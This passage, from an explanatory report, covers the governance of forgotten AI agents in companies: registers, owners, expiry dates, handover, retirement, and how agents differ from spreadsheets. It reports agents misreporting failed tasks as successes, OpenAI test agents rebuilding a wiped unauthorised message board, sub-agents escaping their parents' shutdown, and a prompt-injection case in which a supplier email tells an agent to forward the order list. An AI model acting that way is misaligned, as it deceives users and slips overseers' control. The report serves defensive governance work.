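| Owner, and the organisation that runs it | The purchasing clerk; the company |
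| Purpose | Keep the production line supplied during the shortage |
| Permitted systems, tools and users | Read the order list; send from the purchasing mailbox |
| Model, instruction and memory | An outside supplier's model; the clerk's instruction; notes on suppliers to leave alone |
| Right to create other agents | None |
| Actions that need a person's approval | Any email to a supplier in a legal dispute |
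| Risk rating and logging | Medium; keep a copy of every email |
| Expiry date | End of June |
| Trigger | Every Monday at eight o'clock |
| People who rely on the results | The production planner |

The trigger belongs in the entry because it keeps a forgotten agent running, and whoever stops the agent has to find it. The last row helps a new owner decide whether stopping the agent would hurt anyone.

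Surapani and colleagues use four states: registered, active, suspended and retired. A retired agent keeps its entry, so investigators can still find out what it was allowed to do. They would also require fresh approval when an agent gains a new tool. An agent approved to read a calendar poses a different risk once it can make payments, even if its instruction hasn't changed.

A long form conflicts with their own advice to make registration easy. As a compromise, people could enter the agent's purpose and owner, and the platform could fill in the model, permissions and creation date. An agent that only drafts a weekly summary for its author hardly needs the full form.

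### A person, a team or a job title

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person, rather than a committee, function or title, who can be asked afterwards why a decision was made. Naming someone makes it harder for others to assume that somebody else is responsible, as managers did with some of the bank's spreadsheets. The weakness of relying on one person is that people leave, fall ill and change jobs.

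A team is more likely than a single owner to have somebody available, and its members can share what they know about the agent. But if an agent's entry lists "Purchasing" as the owner and a supplier complains, each of the six people in that department may leave the complaint to the others. Another problem, according to South, is that the common standards for granting access were designed for individual users, and no popular one supports agents that work for a whole team.

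If an agent's owner is recorded as a job title, such as "purchasing manager", responsibility passes automatically to the next person in that job. This is convenient, but the new manager may not know the agent exists. The record also no longer identifies anyone if the post is vacant or is cut in a reorganisation.

A named person is the best choice for the main owner, because only a person can explain the agent and decide to stop it. The entry could also list a deputy, the role a successor should come from and, if the owner can't explain the agent, someone who can.

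### How Microsoft assigns responsibility

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a system for giving agents their own identities, divides the work of looking after an agent among three roles. These include the "owner", whose role is mainly technical, and the "sponsor", who answers for the agent's purpose.

| Microsoft's role | Is it required? | Who can hold it | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Yes, at creation | People and certain groups | Disable the agent's identity, delete it recoverably, change its sponsors |
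| Owner | No | People and software accounts, but not groups | Change settings and credentials; disable, restore or permanently delete the identity |
| Manager | No | Individual people | Request access for the agent's user account, but not change or delete the agent |

Someone who creates an agent's identity through an application without naming a sponsor normally becomes the sponsor. Administrators are an exception, so that they don't become responsible for every agent they help set up. When a sponsor leaves, a workflow described in Microsoft's *Agent sponsor tasks* can pass the role to the sponsor's manager.

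Microsoft allows an identity to have up to 100 sponsors, including groups, and every member of a group has a sponsor's rights. Microsoft (2026) has restricted new group sponsors to two types, one of which updates its membership automatically. Automatic updates may keep the list of members current, but members won't learn from them that they are responsible for the agent.

Until September 2026, Microsoft's documentation described sponsors as able to enable and disable an agent's identity. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which tracks changes to the documentation, shows that in the current version they can disable it but must ask an owner or administrator to restore it. This reasonably limits what a non-technical person can switch on, but a sponsor who can't undo a mistake may hesitate to disable an agent they have doubts about, especially since there may be no technical owner to ask.

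These rules apply only to agents that have an identity in the system, so a script running under the clerk's own account would have no sponsor. Agents can also lose their owners, and the Agent 365 dashboard prompts administrators to assign new ones. For agents that staff share with each other, Microsoft supports reassignment only if the agent was built with one of two Microsoft tools.

### What a named owner must know and be able to stop

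A company could fill in every owner field in an afternoon by copying names from the staff list, without anyone learning anything more about the agents. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar point about records of decisions, writing that if the record can change nothing, "the name is decoration". They define control as being able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system in time to make a difference.

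For an agent, this suggests some questions that its owner should be able to answer without looking for the author:

- What is the agent for, and does anyone still need it?
- What starts it, and which systems can it reach?
- What did it do the last time it ran?
- Who would be affected if it stopped tomorrow?
- How can the owner stop it, and has anyone tried?

The person who knows about a problem with an agent needs the authority to stop it, or a quick way to reach someone who has that authority. At the Hobart Cup, the starter knew about the mistake, but only the chief steward could postpone the race. Similarly, an agent's owner might be able to explain the Monday emails but need three signatures to stop them. Even an owner who can stop them with a click has no reason to do so without seeing the suppliers' complaints.

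The stop also has to work. Disabling an agent's identity will not stop its emails if it sends them with a separate mailbox key, as the clerk's agent might. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". An owner could test the stop by pausing the agent on a quiet Monday and checking that no emails go out.

Owners also need time to keep track of their agents. Someone who owns 200 agents can't know what all of them did last week, however senior or conscientious they are. An auditor could pick 20 entries at random and ask each owner to explain the agent and then stop it while the auditor watches. The percentage of agents whose owners can do both would be far more useful to the company than the percentage of entries that name an owner.

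## Expiry dates, handover and shutdown

An owner who can stop an agent may never get round to it. The outcome then depends on a default that somebody chose, perhaps without thinking, when setting the agent up. The agent either runs until someone stops it or stops on a set date unless someone renews it. An expiry date stops forgotten agents, but it also stops useful ones whose owners don't renew them in time.

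Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer the second default and compare it to a sunset clause, which makes a law lapse unless legislators renew it. In the invented register entry, the purchasing clerk's agent expires at the end of June. Recording that date in the register would not by itself stop the agent. If the platform enforced the date, the emails would stop within weeks of the company's decision to reserve supplier contact for account managers, even if nobody had thought about the agent since the clerk left in March.

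### Expiry rules already in use

GitHub, where programmers store and share code, also runs scheduled jobs for them, such as a nightly test. According to GitHub's *Disabling and enabling a workflow*, it switches off these jobs when a public project has had no activity for 60 days. The job's file stays in place, and people can easily switch the job back on. Because the rule depends on activity in the project and not on the job, a job that runs perfectly every Monday will still stop about two months after people stop working on the project. This suits forgotten jobs well, but the rule covers only public projects, and a company's internal code is usually private.

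Office staff use Microsoft's Power Automate to build automations called flows. *Can anyone tell me what's the limitation on a free Microsoft power automate account?*, a thread on Microsoft's user forum, quotes the rule for free, trial and Microsoft 365 plans. Microsoft emails the creator of any flow that has not started successfully for 90 days, and switches the flow off if the creator does nothing in the next 30. iTeach MSU's *Auto shut-off of flows* (2024), from Michigan State University, describes the same rule. Like any dormancy test, this rule would miss the clerk's agent. If a flow's creator has left the company, the warning may also go to a mailbox that nobody reads.

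Some AI products also have expiry rules. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes tasks that repeat a prompt during a session with Claude Code, its programming agent, for example to check on a long-running build. These tasks expire after seven days, however useful they are, according to the guide *Claude Scheduled Tasks*. Anthropic also offers scheduled tasks that run on its own servers. These are much closer to the clerk's agent because they keep running after the user closes the session or turns off the computer.

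OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* says that inactive tasks may pause automatically, but doesn't specify after how long. Tasks that watch for a change can also stop when they meet a condition the user set. This can work better than an expiry date. For example, the clerk could have told the agent to stop when the shortage ended, provided the agent had a way to find out. But users can also set a recurring task never to end, as in OpenAI's example of a reminder about a parent's birthday.

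The rules at GitHub and Microsoft seem to exist mainly to save computing capacity. GitHub says it aims to prevent unnecessary runs. In a forum thread started by Fredrik_Olofsso, another user relayed Microsoft's explanation that many people try out a flow and never come back, and that abandoned flows can use up capacity without their owners' knowledge. Flows on Microsoft's other paid plans don't expire, and Microsoft recommends one of those plans to businesses that want to avoid the shut-off. A company that takes this advice keeps its forgotten flows switched on along with its rarely used ones.

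### How many agents renewal would remove

Suppose a firm's staff create 50 agents a month, each useful for six months on average. At any time, about 50 × 6 = 300 agents are useful. If nobody retires any, the firm has 1,800 agents after three years, and about 1,500 of them are no longer useful.

Now suppose every agent stops after 90 days unless its owner renews it, and owners renew only the agents they still need. An agent can stop being useful at any point between two renewal dates, so it runs unneeded for about 45 days on average. Since 50 agents a month stop being useful, about 50 × 1.5 months = 75 unneeded agents are running alongside the 300 useful ones.

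Owners may not answer so carefully. If they renew unneeded agents half the time, half of those agents get another 90 days, a quarter get 90 more after that, and so on. The extra periods add up to an average of 90 days per agent. An unneeded agent then lasts 135 days, and about 225 remain. In general, with *R* months between renewals and a chance *r* that an owner renews an unneeded agent, its average time in the system after it stops being useful is:

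*R*/2 + *R* × *r*/(1 − *r*)

| Time between renewals | Unneeded agents that owners renew | Unneeded agents remaining | Renewal decisions a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | None | 75 | 125 |
| 90 days | Half | 225 | 175 |
| 90 days | Nine in ten | 1,425, after some years | 575 |
| 30 days | None | 25 | 325 |
| 30 days | Half | 75 | 375 |

A shorter period is not obviously better. Cutting it from 90 days to 30 removes another 50 unneeded agents, but owners have to make 200 more decisions every month. If the extra requests made owners so careless that they renewed half of their unneeded agents, the firm would be back to 75 unneeded agents.

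The calculation assumes that every agent has an owner who responds, and that nobody forgets to renew a useful one. An agent without an owner stops at its next expiry date. Expiry should therefore be especially effective at stopping orphaned agents, but it should also stop any that a department still relies on.

### When an owner leaves

It is easiest to decide what to do with an agent before its owner leaves, while somebody can still explain it. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* describes an automatic transfer of a departing sponsor's agents to the sponsor's manager. Microsoft also offers workflows that email the manager and any other sponsors about the change. Without these workflows, the transfer happens silently, according to Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*.

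Microsoft presents the workflows as a way to prevent orphaned agents. A silent transfer does keep a current employee's name in the register, but it could make the problem harder to spot, because a check against the staff list would no longer flag the agent. A fuller handover might have four steps:

1. Notice. When the clerk resigns, the company lists the clerk's agents and tells the manager, any deputy and the people who receive the agents' work.
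2. Reassignment. A named person agrees to take over each agent. If nobody has agreed by the clerk's last day, the company pauses it.
3. A renewed statement of purpose. The new owner writes down why the company still needs the agent, without copying the old entry, which may refer to a shortage that has ended.
4. Reduced permissions. The company gives the agent new credentials that cover only the new purpose, and cancels the old ones in case the clerk kept a copy.

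The third step makes a handover work like an early renewal. The company has a good reason to pause the agent if the new owner can't explain why it is needed. Surapani and colleagues list events that should lead an organisation to revoke an agent's access, including the completion of a task and a change to the agent's instruction or model. A handover gives somebody a reason to check for these three events.

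An agent that works through the clerk's own account needs attention sooner. If the company keeps the account open after the clerk leaves so that the emails continue, the log will show the agent's actions as those of someone who no longer works there. It would be better to give the agent its own identity while the clerk can still help test it.

Nobody mentioned the spreadsheet's error even during an extended handover at Hobart, so time alone isn't enough. The new owner should ask the clerk directly whether they ever correct or ignore the agent's output, and the two could watch a Monday run together. The clerk might then mention writing to one supplier by hand because the agent always gets that supplier's address wrong.

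Microsoft has built notice and reassignment into a working product, though its documentation doesn't report how many managers review the agents they inherit. The other two steps are closer to a design. Microsoft lets organisations give an agent access for a limited time, and *Control 2.26*, a practitioner's framework for financial firms, would require a person to approve each renewal and record a business reason. Neither source includes a test of whether this leads people to give up access an agent no longer needs. An agent's schedule may also keep starting it after its access has expired and it can no longer do anything.

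### Retiring an agent

Switching an agent off takes a moment, but retiring it properly takes longer. A sensible order is:

1. Find out who and what depends on the agent.
2. Pause it in a way that people can easily reverse.
3. Remove its triggers.
4. Revoke its credentials and delete its identity.
5. Deal with any agents it started.
6. Keep the records.

The first step in Kang and Wang's design is to wait until an agent's users have moved to something else and requests to it have stopped. This suits an agent that answers questions, but the clerk's agent runs on a timetable and receives no requests, so it would look unused even if the production planner relied on the delivery dates it collects. Somebody would have to ask the people who receive its work whether they still use it, and check whether any other file or program reads that work. Kang and Wang didn't test how well their rule finds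 the people and programs that depend on an agent.

The pause tests whether the first step missed anyone. It has to last until the agent would next have run, plus enough time for people to notice the missing output. A two-week pause can't show whether anyone uses a quarterly report. Even a long pause without complaints is only weak evidence that nobody needs the agent, because the planner might notice that the delivery dates are missing without knowing that an agent collected them. The company should announce the pause and name somebody to contact.

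The company can then remove the triggers, including any schedule, web address or message that starts the agent. It should also look for other automations that would switch the agent back on. In ChatGPT, deleting the chat attached to a task only pauses the task. If the user has shared the task, other people may have made copies, which remain after the user deletes the shared link. The company should also remove code it no longer needs, as Knight Capital's losses showed.

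South argues that an organisation must revoke an agent's credentials and also delete the agent's identity from its central system and from every connected system that recognises it. Otherwise old permissions can remain, and anyone who manages to use that identity again could have them. Before revoking a shared key, the company has to find out what else uses it. For example, the program that sends order confirmations might also use the mailbox key, in which case it needs a new key first. If an attacker may have the key, however, the company should revoke it immediately and find out afterwards what has stopped working.

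The fifth step is the least settled. An agent can pass part of its authority to a second agent, which can pass some of it to a third. If their credentials can be checked without contacting the system that issued them, cancelling the first agent's access may not stop the others. South calls this problem largely unsolved, although standards for sending cancellations between systems are in development. Until then, an organisation can limit how many times each credential can be used. If the second agent's credential allows 20 emails, that agent can send at most 20, even if the cancellation never arrives.

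Finally, the company should keep the agent's register entry and mark the agent as retired, as Surapani and colleagues recommend. It would also help to record who stopped the agent, when and why, so that the next person who thinks of chasing suppliers automatically can find out what went wrong before. South adds that the organisation must transfer or dispose of whatever the agent held. The clerk's agent, for example, held notes about which suppliers to leave alone, and an account manager may want them.

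### Objections to automatic expiry

The most practical objection is that an expiry rule can stop something people need. Microsoft did this to Power Automate users when it switched off flows after 60 days, with seven days' notice. In a thread started by Fredrik_Olofsso, the first person to reply called the loss of quarterly and annual flows a bug, but another user later reported that Microsoft had intended the rule. One person used a flow to approve changes to quality documents, and those changes came in clusters with long gaps between them. Another used one to raise an alert when classroom equipment failed. A third complained that new flows were being switched off before their first run. People with no complaints had little reason to post, so the thread can't show how often the rule stopped needed work.

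The later rule is more lenient. It allows 120 days (90 plus a further 30), which is long enough for a quarterly flow to run again, though its creator may get a warning shortly before it does. The rule would still turn off an annual flow on the same plan. Flows that run rarely can also fail without any expiry rule because, according to Microsoft, the stored sign-ins they use to access other systems lapse after about 90 days without use.

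A company can reduce the risk of stopping agents it still needs by matching each agent's expiry date to its schedule, giving plenty of notice and pausing agents before deleting anything. One forum user asked for something simpler, an email with a box to tick if the flow was still in use. Alerts need more care than reports, since people notice when a report fails to arrive but may not notice that an alert has been off for months. For an important alert, the company could send the expiry warning to a second person if the owner doesn't reply, and keep the alert running until somebody decides. GitHub and Microsoft have shown that automatic expiry can work on large platforms and can be easy to reverse. But they don't report how many needed jobs they stopped, and the suggestions for alerts are only designs.

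People may also renew agents out of habit. South expects users who receive too many permission requests to start approving them without thinking, and renewal requests could have the same effect. Some people have automated renewal. A user in the Power Automate thread recommended a flow that reads Microsoft's shut-off email and switches the affected flow back on. iTeach MSU mentions similar workarounds, and the public tool *Keepalive Workflow* does the equivalent for scheduled jobs on GitHub. This is understandable when an automated job is useful and seldom needs attention. But if software renews every agent, nobody decides which ones to keep, and the firm with 50 new agents a month will again build up toward 1,500 unneeded ones.

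Asking owners for a written reason, as *Control 2.26* does, might slow them down, though they could paste in the same sentence every time. Showing them what the agent did last month and who received its output might help more. Neither idea has evidence that it makes people more honest or careful. A firm could test them on agents that are about to expire. First, someone other than the owners would ask the recipients which agents they still need. The firm would then send half the owners the usual request and the other half the more detailed one, and count how many unneeded agents each group renewed. The result would also give the firm its own value of *r* for the formula.

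The people who do the work of shutting agents down often gain nothing from it. Microsoft saved capacity by switching off idle flows, while one administrator in the thread complained that they had no time to read all the warnings. Inside a company, an owner might spend an afternoon tracing who uses an agent, then get the blame if something breaks. Shutting the agent down lowers the risk of a future incident, but that mostly helps other people. Leaving it alone spares the owner that work and risk, so it is a reasonable choice for them even when it is bad for the company.

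One reply is to have a central team do the work, so that the owner only has to answer questions. Another is to give owners something in return. On most plans, ChatGPT limits each user to between three and 15 active tasks, and a user at the limit has to pause or delete a task, or wait for one to finish, before adding another. A task can also use up part of the user's allowance even when it has nothing to report. Users therefore have a reason to stop old tasks.

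These limits are in use, but OpenAI doesn't report whether they lead people to stop tasks they no longer need. In a company, a strict limit might instead push staff to build agents where nobody counts them, or to delete a colleague's useful agent to make room for their own. A central retirement team avoids both problems, but it needs a budget, and the international bank's spreadsheet project shows how quickly support for central work can disappear.

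## Where the comparison with spreadsheets fails

An old spreadsheet usually does nothing once people stop opening it, but an agent can keep acting after everyone has lost interest in it. That is why retiring an agent takes a six-step procedure and retiring a spreadsheet does not. Most of the other differences also make a forgotten agent more dangerous than a forgotten spreadsheet, but a few make it easier to find or stop.

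### Waiting for a person

Thorne and Collins find that the worst spreadsheet failures depend less on the size of the error than on how much people rely on the file. People have to act on the result, so they have some chances to catch the error first. In 2026 California's Sutter County received about $105 million in state education money instead of $25 million, because one row had shifted in the Excel file used to distribute the funds. The people who used the file missed the error, but the county noticed the extra $80 million and returned it. If an agent had read the file and sent the payments, only the recipients would have had a chance to notice.

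Rosenbacke and colleagues want machines to work like a train with a dead man's handle, which stops when the driver lets go. Most spreadsheets already stop when people stop using them, though only by accident. But the purchasing clerk's agent keeps running until somebody stops it.

Some spreadsheets also run unattended, such as the accounts macro that Murphy describes, which ran overnight. An agent that only drafts emails for a person to send does little harm once nobody reads the drafts. But acting alone makes a forgotten agent considerably more dangerous if it sends, pays or deletes.

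### Credentials and messages from outside

Someone who gets hold of a forgotten spreadsheet can read its contents, but someone with a forgotten agent's credentials can also act. With the clerk's mailbox key, they could write to suppliers in the company's name and ask for payments to go to a new bank account. Thorne and Collins classed only one of their 121 incidents as an attack that used a spreadsheet. That count may understate such attacks, since a list of spreadsheet mistakes is an unlikely place to record them.

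An attacker may not need the key. Surapani and colleagues point out that the inbox an agent reads is also a source of hostile instructions. Suppose the clerk had let the agent read suppliers' replies to pick up new delivery dates. Anyone able to email the purchasing mailbox could then tell the agent to forward the order list. If the agent did so, it would be using a valid key for an action that key allows, so an ordinary access check would not stop it. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

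Companies often rely on people to catch an agent that exceeds its defined scope. In the Token Security survey, as reported in IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026), 38 per cent of respondents require a person's approval in such cases and 24 per cent require a log entry, while only 11 per cent block the action automatically. Approval is a safeguard against an orphaned agent only if the request reaches somebody who still works at the company and knows what the agent is for.

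### Behaviour that changes without an edit

A spreadsheet formula normally calculates the same way for years unless somebody edits it. An agent's behaviour also depends on its model, tools and memory, all of which can change while its instructions stay the same.

Providers often offer a general model name that points to whichever version they currently recommend. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine providers and found that only two published a central list showing which version each general name stood for. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 for several successive versions of its model. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one described in its safety tests. These findings concern disclosure, so they do not show how often hidden changes caused harm.

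Other studies found that a model's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Choosing a fixed version helps but may not be enough. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a test run on a dated version of GPT-4o eight times in May and eight times in June. A strong effect in May had vanished completely in June. The paper infers that OpenAI updated the model without announcing it, though the researchers could not see inside the service and this is a single case. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a similar change in another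 fixed version. One component of the model's bias halved between June and August, while a related one did not change.

An openly announced upgrade can also introduce errors. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that a new version can be more accurate on average and still fail on cases the old one handled correctly, and that no single signal reliably predicts which cases those will be. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured such regressions in models judging whether documents match a search. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 produced a regression rate of 4.8 per cent with one prompt and 11.5 per cent with another that imposed a rigid series of steps. If the same rates applied to an agent that checked 40 orders every Monday, the upgrade would cause it to get about two to five of them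 wrong each week. An attentive owner might notice the errors and adjust the instruction, but an orphaned agent has nobody to do this.

Tools change quickly too. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) monitored public servers that offer tools to agents, and found that the share that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 per cent in 12 weeks. In a separate collection of 515 servers, the latest versions had modified or dropped 54.6 per cent of the original tools. Public servers are probably less stable than a company's own order system. When Liu and colleagues simulated such changes to tools, GPT-5.4's task performance fell by 13.7 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

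Memory can make an agent worse at coping with change. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task in a simulated calendar, task list or mail program, then a similar task after an unannounced change. In one run, the change renamed the calendar's field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". The agent received a definition with the new name but still used the old one. The calendar accepted the request and stored an event with no participants, and the agent told the user that it had scheduled the event.

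When the documentation did not explain what a value meant, agents with up-to-date experience succeeded in all tasks, agents with no experience in 63 per cent, and agents with outdated experience in 23 per cent. More experience made the failure worse. With complete documentation, agents with outdated experience reported success in 347 of their 348 failed runs. Xu and colleagues deliberately built services that accept outdated requests without an error, and their six models did not include the strongest ones, so these rates do not predict how office agents would perform. They do suggest that a year of successful Monday runs could leave the clerk's agent less able to cope with a new order system.

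A replacement model can also pick up its predecessor's habits. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through sequences of shopping, travel-planning and search tasks. In the shopping tasks, a larger model given a smaller model's history mentioned verification far less often than it did with its own history, and almost as rarely as the smaller model. Passing on a summary instead of the full history reduced the effect. Upgrading the model may therefore change an agent with a memory in ways that tests on a copy without that memory would miss.

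All this makes a forgotten agent more dangerous than a forgotten spreadsheet, because a test it passed last year is a less reliable guide to what it will do next. Spreadsheets also break when other files change, as the broken links in finance departments showed, but their formulas keep the same meaning.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that whenever a provider releases a new version of an agent's model, the agent should be suspended until it passes its tests again. It argues that ordinary change control would miss the release because the organisation itself has changed nothing. Nobody would ask for new tests of an orphaned agent, so the suspension would work like an expiry date. However, the rule would miss any update that the company doesn't hear about.

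### Agents that start other agents

A person has to copy a spreadsheet, and the copy does nothing until someone opens it, whereas an agent with the right tools can start another agent that begins work at once. Surapani and colleagues warn that these sub-agents can have hidden instructions, separate memories and their own credentials, so their authority can come to differ from what the original person allowed.

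Suppose the clerk's Monday agent set up a helper to check one unreliable supplier every day. Stopping the agent might not stop the helper. A check against the staff list might not flag the helper either, because the agent that created it was never on the staff. One precaution would be to give every helper the same human owner as the agent that started it, and an expiry date no later than that agent's.

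There is little evidence on how often agents in offices start other agents. The nearest case comes from OpenAI's internal training and security tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI wiped a message board that agents there had been using, and that the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. Engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Those agents were very different from a purchasing assistant, and they built a message board rather than more agents. But the case shows that removing what an agent made may achieve little while the agent is still running. Agents starting other agents could become the most serious difference from spreadsheets, but it is currently the difference with the least evidence.

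### When the provider withdraws the model

A spreadsheet from 1997 may still open today, but an agent tied to a particular model stops working much sooner. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail. Claude Opus 4.1, which had the date 5 August 2025 in its name, stopped working through Anthropic's own service exactly a year later. Claude Haiku 3, from March 2024, lasted about 25 months. A script tied to either model could not have lasted as long as the average Robeco spreadsheet unless somebody edited it.

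Retiring a model can also stop automations that use it on other companies' platforms, which gives them an automatic expiry that no company had to design. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned customers that automations using two Claude models would fail after that date. UiPath's *Community LLM Models Deprecation* told users to choose a new model and redeploy each agent by 31 August 2026 to avoid failures. Presumably, nobody would have done this for a forgotten agent.

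Other platforms keep the agent going with a different model. Moveworks' *Model Update* (2026) announced that the company had already moved existing agents from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and that customers did not need to do anything. This is convenient for agents that people use, but it removes a forgotten agent's expiry and changes its behaviour.

The withdrawal of one model can stop some agents and move others to a newer model. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, so a home-made script that named it would have stopped. itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, which passes on a Microsoft notice, says agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio would move automatically to newer models from 30 May. For an earlier model change in Copilot Studio, Microsoft let customers keep the old model for 30 days, but only if somebody had turned that setting on.

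On Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers, customers choose whether a deployment stops when its model retires, moves to a new version at that point, or moves as soon as a new default appears. Whoever sets up an agent there is therefore also deciding, probably without realizing it, what will happen to the agent after everyone has forgotten it.

Even when the withdrawal of a model stops an agent from working, the agent's schedule and access remain in place. The clerk's script would still start every Monday and fail, and the mailbox key would still work. Withdrawal can also stop an agent that the accounts department needs. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and OpenAI promises at least six months for most generally available ones, though perhaps only two weeks for previews. Both email the customers who are using the model, which may not help if the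 account's contact is the clerk. Withdrawal makes forgotten agents less dangerous if it stops them, but possibly more dangerous if the platform switches them to another model.

### What a company can see and switch off

A platform can keep track of agents in a way that a shared drive of workbooks cannot. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* explains what happens when the owner of a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions, leaves the organisation. The GPT passes to an administrator and is marked "unassigned", which gives it a nominal owner and shows that somebody still needs to review it. Administrators can also get records of conversations with it. Like spreadsheets, though, these GPTs run only when a person uses them. OpenAI plans to retire most of them on 11 December 2026, which will remove many forgotten ones at once unless somebody converts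 them first.

Anthropic lets customers download their usage by API key and by model. An unrecognised key that makes requests every Monday at eight is a good lead to a forgotten agent.

Stopping an agent can also be easier than withdrawing a spreadsheet. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the comparison of a product recall, in which a carmaker must be able to find and take back every car it sold. Once a spreadsheet has been shared, its owner usually cannot do this. Blackpool Teaching Hospitals left workbooks online for ten months with hidden personal data about thousands of staff, and taking the files down could not retrieve any copies people had already downloaded. By contrast, a company can cancel an agent's mailbox key in one place, even if it doesn't know where the agent is running.

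These advantages are strongest on a company platform. The table works out what would happen if the clerk had run the agent elsewhere.

| | Company platform | The clerk's own laptop, with a key to the company mailbox | The clerk's private AI account, using forwarded emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company see its runs? | Yes, in the platform's records | Only its use of the key and the emails it sends | No, only the forwarding |
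| Can the company stop it by cancelling access? | Yes | Yes, by cancelling the key | Only by ending the forwarding, and the agent could still use what it already has |
| Could an AI search find it? | Probably | It could find the key, but not the instruction | It might find the forwarding rule |
| What if the provider withdraws the model? | It stops or changes, depending on the platform | It stops if the script names that version | It stops or changes, and any notice goes to the clerk |

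A company laptop would be safer than the clerk's own, because the clerk has to return it. On a private laptop, cancelling credentials is the only one of these safeguards that clearly still works, and even that may not be enough if the agent runs on a private account. The safety advantages that agents have over spreadsheets therefore depend largely on where staff build them, and are smallest for the agents least likely to appear on a register.

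### AI as an auditor of old agents

AI could do much of the tedious work of sorting through old agents. It could read each agent's instructions, compare them with the run log, write a short description and list questions for the likely owner. Instructions in ordinary language may be easier to interpret than undocumented formulas, but AI can also help people understand old spreadsheets, which reduces this advantage. AI checks of workbooks and documents have had mixed results, and these don't show how well AI would audit agents.

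Simply asking the old agent whether it is working would be unwise, because the failed agents in the experiments by Xu and colleagues nearly always reported success. Making them check the stored result after each change worked, though it took more than twice as many calls to the model. An AI auditor should likewise compare an agent's reports with the emails it sent or the records it changed. Choi and colleagues did not study audits, but their results suggest giving the auditor a summary of the old agent's history instead of the full version, from which it might pick up the same habits.

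Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the legal rule that one witness is not enough, and add that "one model checking one model is one witness". A second model could have the same blind spots as the first, just as human inspectors share blind spots with each other. Neither model could tell from a log that the company's policy on supplier contact had changed. AI probably makes forgotten agents easier to find and describe, but somebody who knows the business still has to decide whether those agents are needed.

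### Three views of a forgotten agent

Spreadsheet researchers have reason to expect the same mistakes to recur with new technology. Thorne and Collins show how little difference warnings can make. In November 2023 Britain's data-protection regulator told public authorities to stop releasing original spreadsheets in answer to information requests, but similar leaks continued. In one, South Gloucestershire Council exposed the details of 625 people on hidden worksheets. Thorne and Collins conclude that the mistakes have stayed the same for three decades while organisations have given spreadsheets more authority. If the causes are haste, convenience and unclear responsibility, a new technology will not remove them. Applying this argument to unattended agents is an inference, but it fits well with how staff create and abandon them.

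Identity-security firms reply that an agent is a different kind of thing. Itamar Apelblat of Token Security calls agents "a new type of identity" and says that "legacy controls don't work". The firm sells controls for agents, so it gains if customers agree, but its argument is still a good one. No spreadsheet register had to record what a workbook could log in to, and for an agent that is often the most important fact. Surapani and colleagues, who excluded vendor marketing from their review, support part of this. A valid credential proves which agent made a request, but not that any person authorised that particular action. But they also write that none of the underlying security principles is new. The old controls need adapting, which is a weaker claim than Apelblat's.

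Rosenbacke and colleagues see an agent as a standing instruction. Societies have long used powers of attorney and sunset clauses to manage authority that outlasts the moment when someone granted it. Because these devices don't depend on how the technology works, a company can adopt them without waiting for a new product. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that the devices were made for slower systems whose effects people could mostly undo, and call them "principles, not proof". Speed is less of a problem for an agent that sends a few emails a week than for the frontier systems they mainly have in mind, but people still can't undo the emails it sends.

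Which of these views is right depends on whether the software acts when nobody is paying attention. If agents acted only when a person prompted them, the history of spreadsheets would be a sufficient guide. Forgotten agents would mostly cause clutter and lost knowledge, and a register listing each agent's owner would deal with much of that. This is roughly the situation with custom GPTs.

The clerk's agent needs a control that works even when nobody thinks about it. A register fails this test because somebody has to read it and act. Credential limits pass, but they would not have stopped the Monday emails, which were always within the agent's permissions. An expiry date would have stopped them. The third view is therefore the most useful for agents that run on a schedule or trigger, while the second is the better guide to attackers and stolen keys.

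Rosenbacke and colleagues' comparison with a power of attorney needs one change, because a person who grants a power of attorney chooses who will hold it, whereas a provider can replace an agent's model without asking the person who set the agent up. An agent's authority should therefore lapse when the company learns that the model has been replaced, as well as on a fixed date. The agent's credentials should expire too. If the clerk's agent runs on a private laptop, the company can't make it expire, but it can still end the agent's access to the mailbox by making the key expire.
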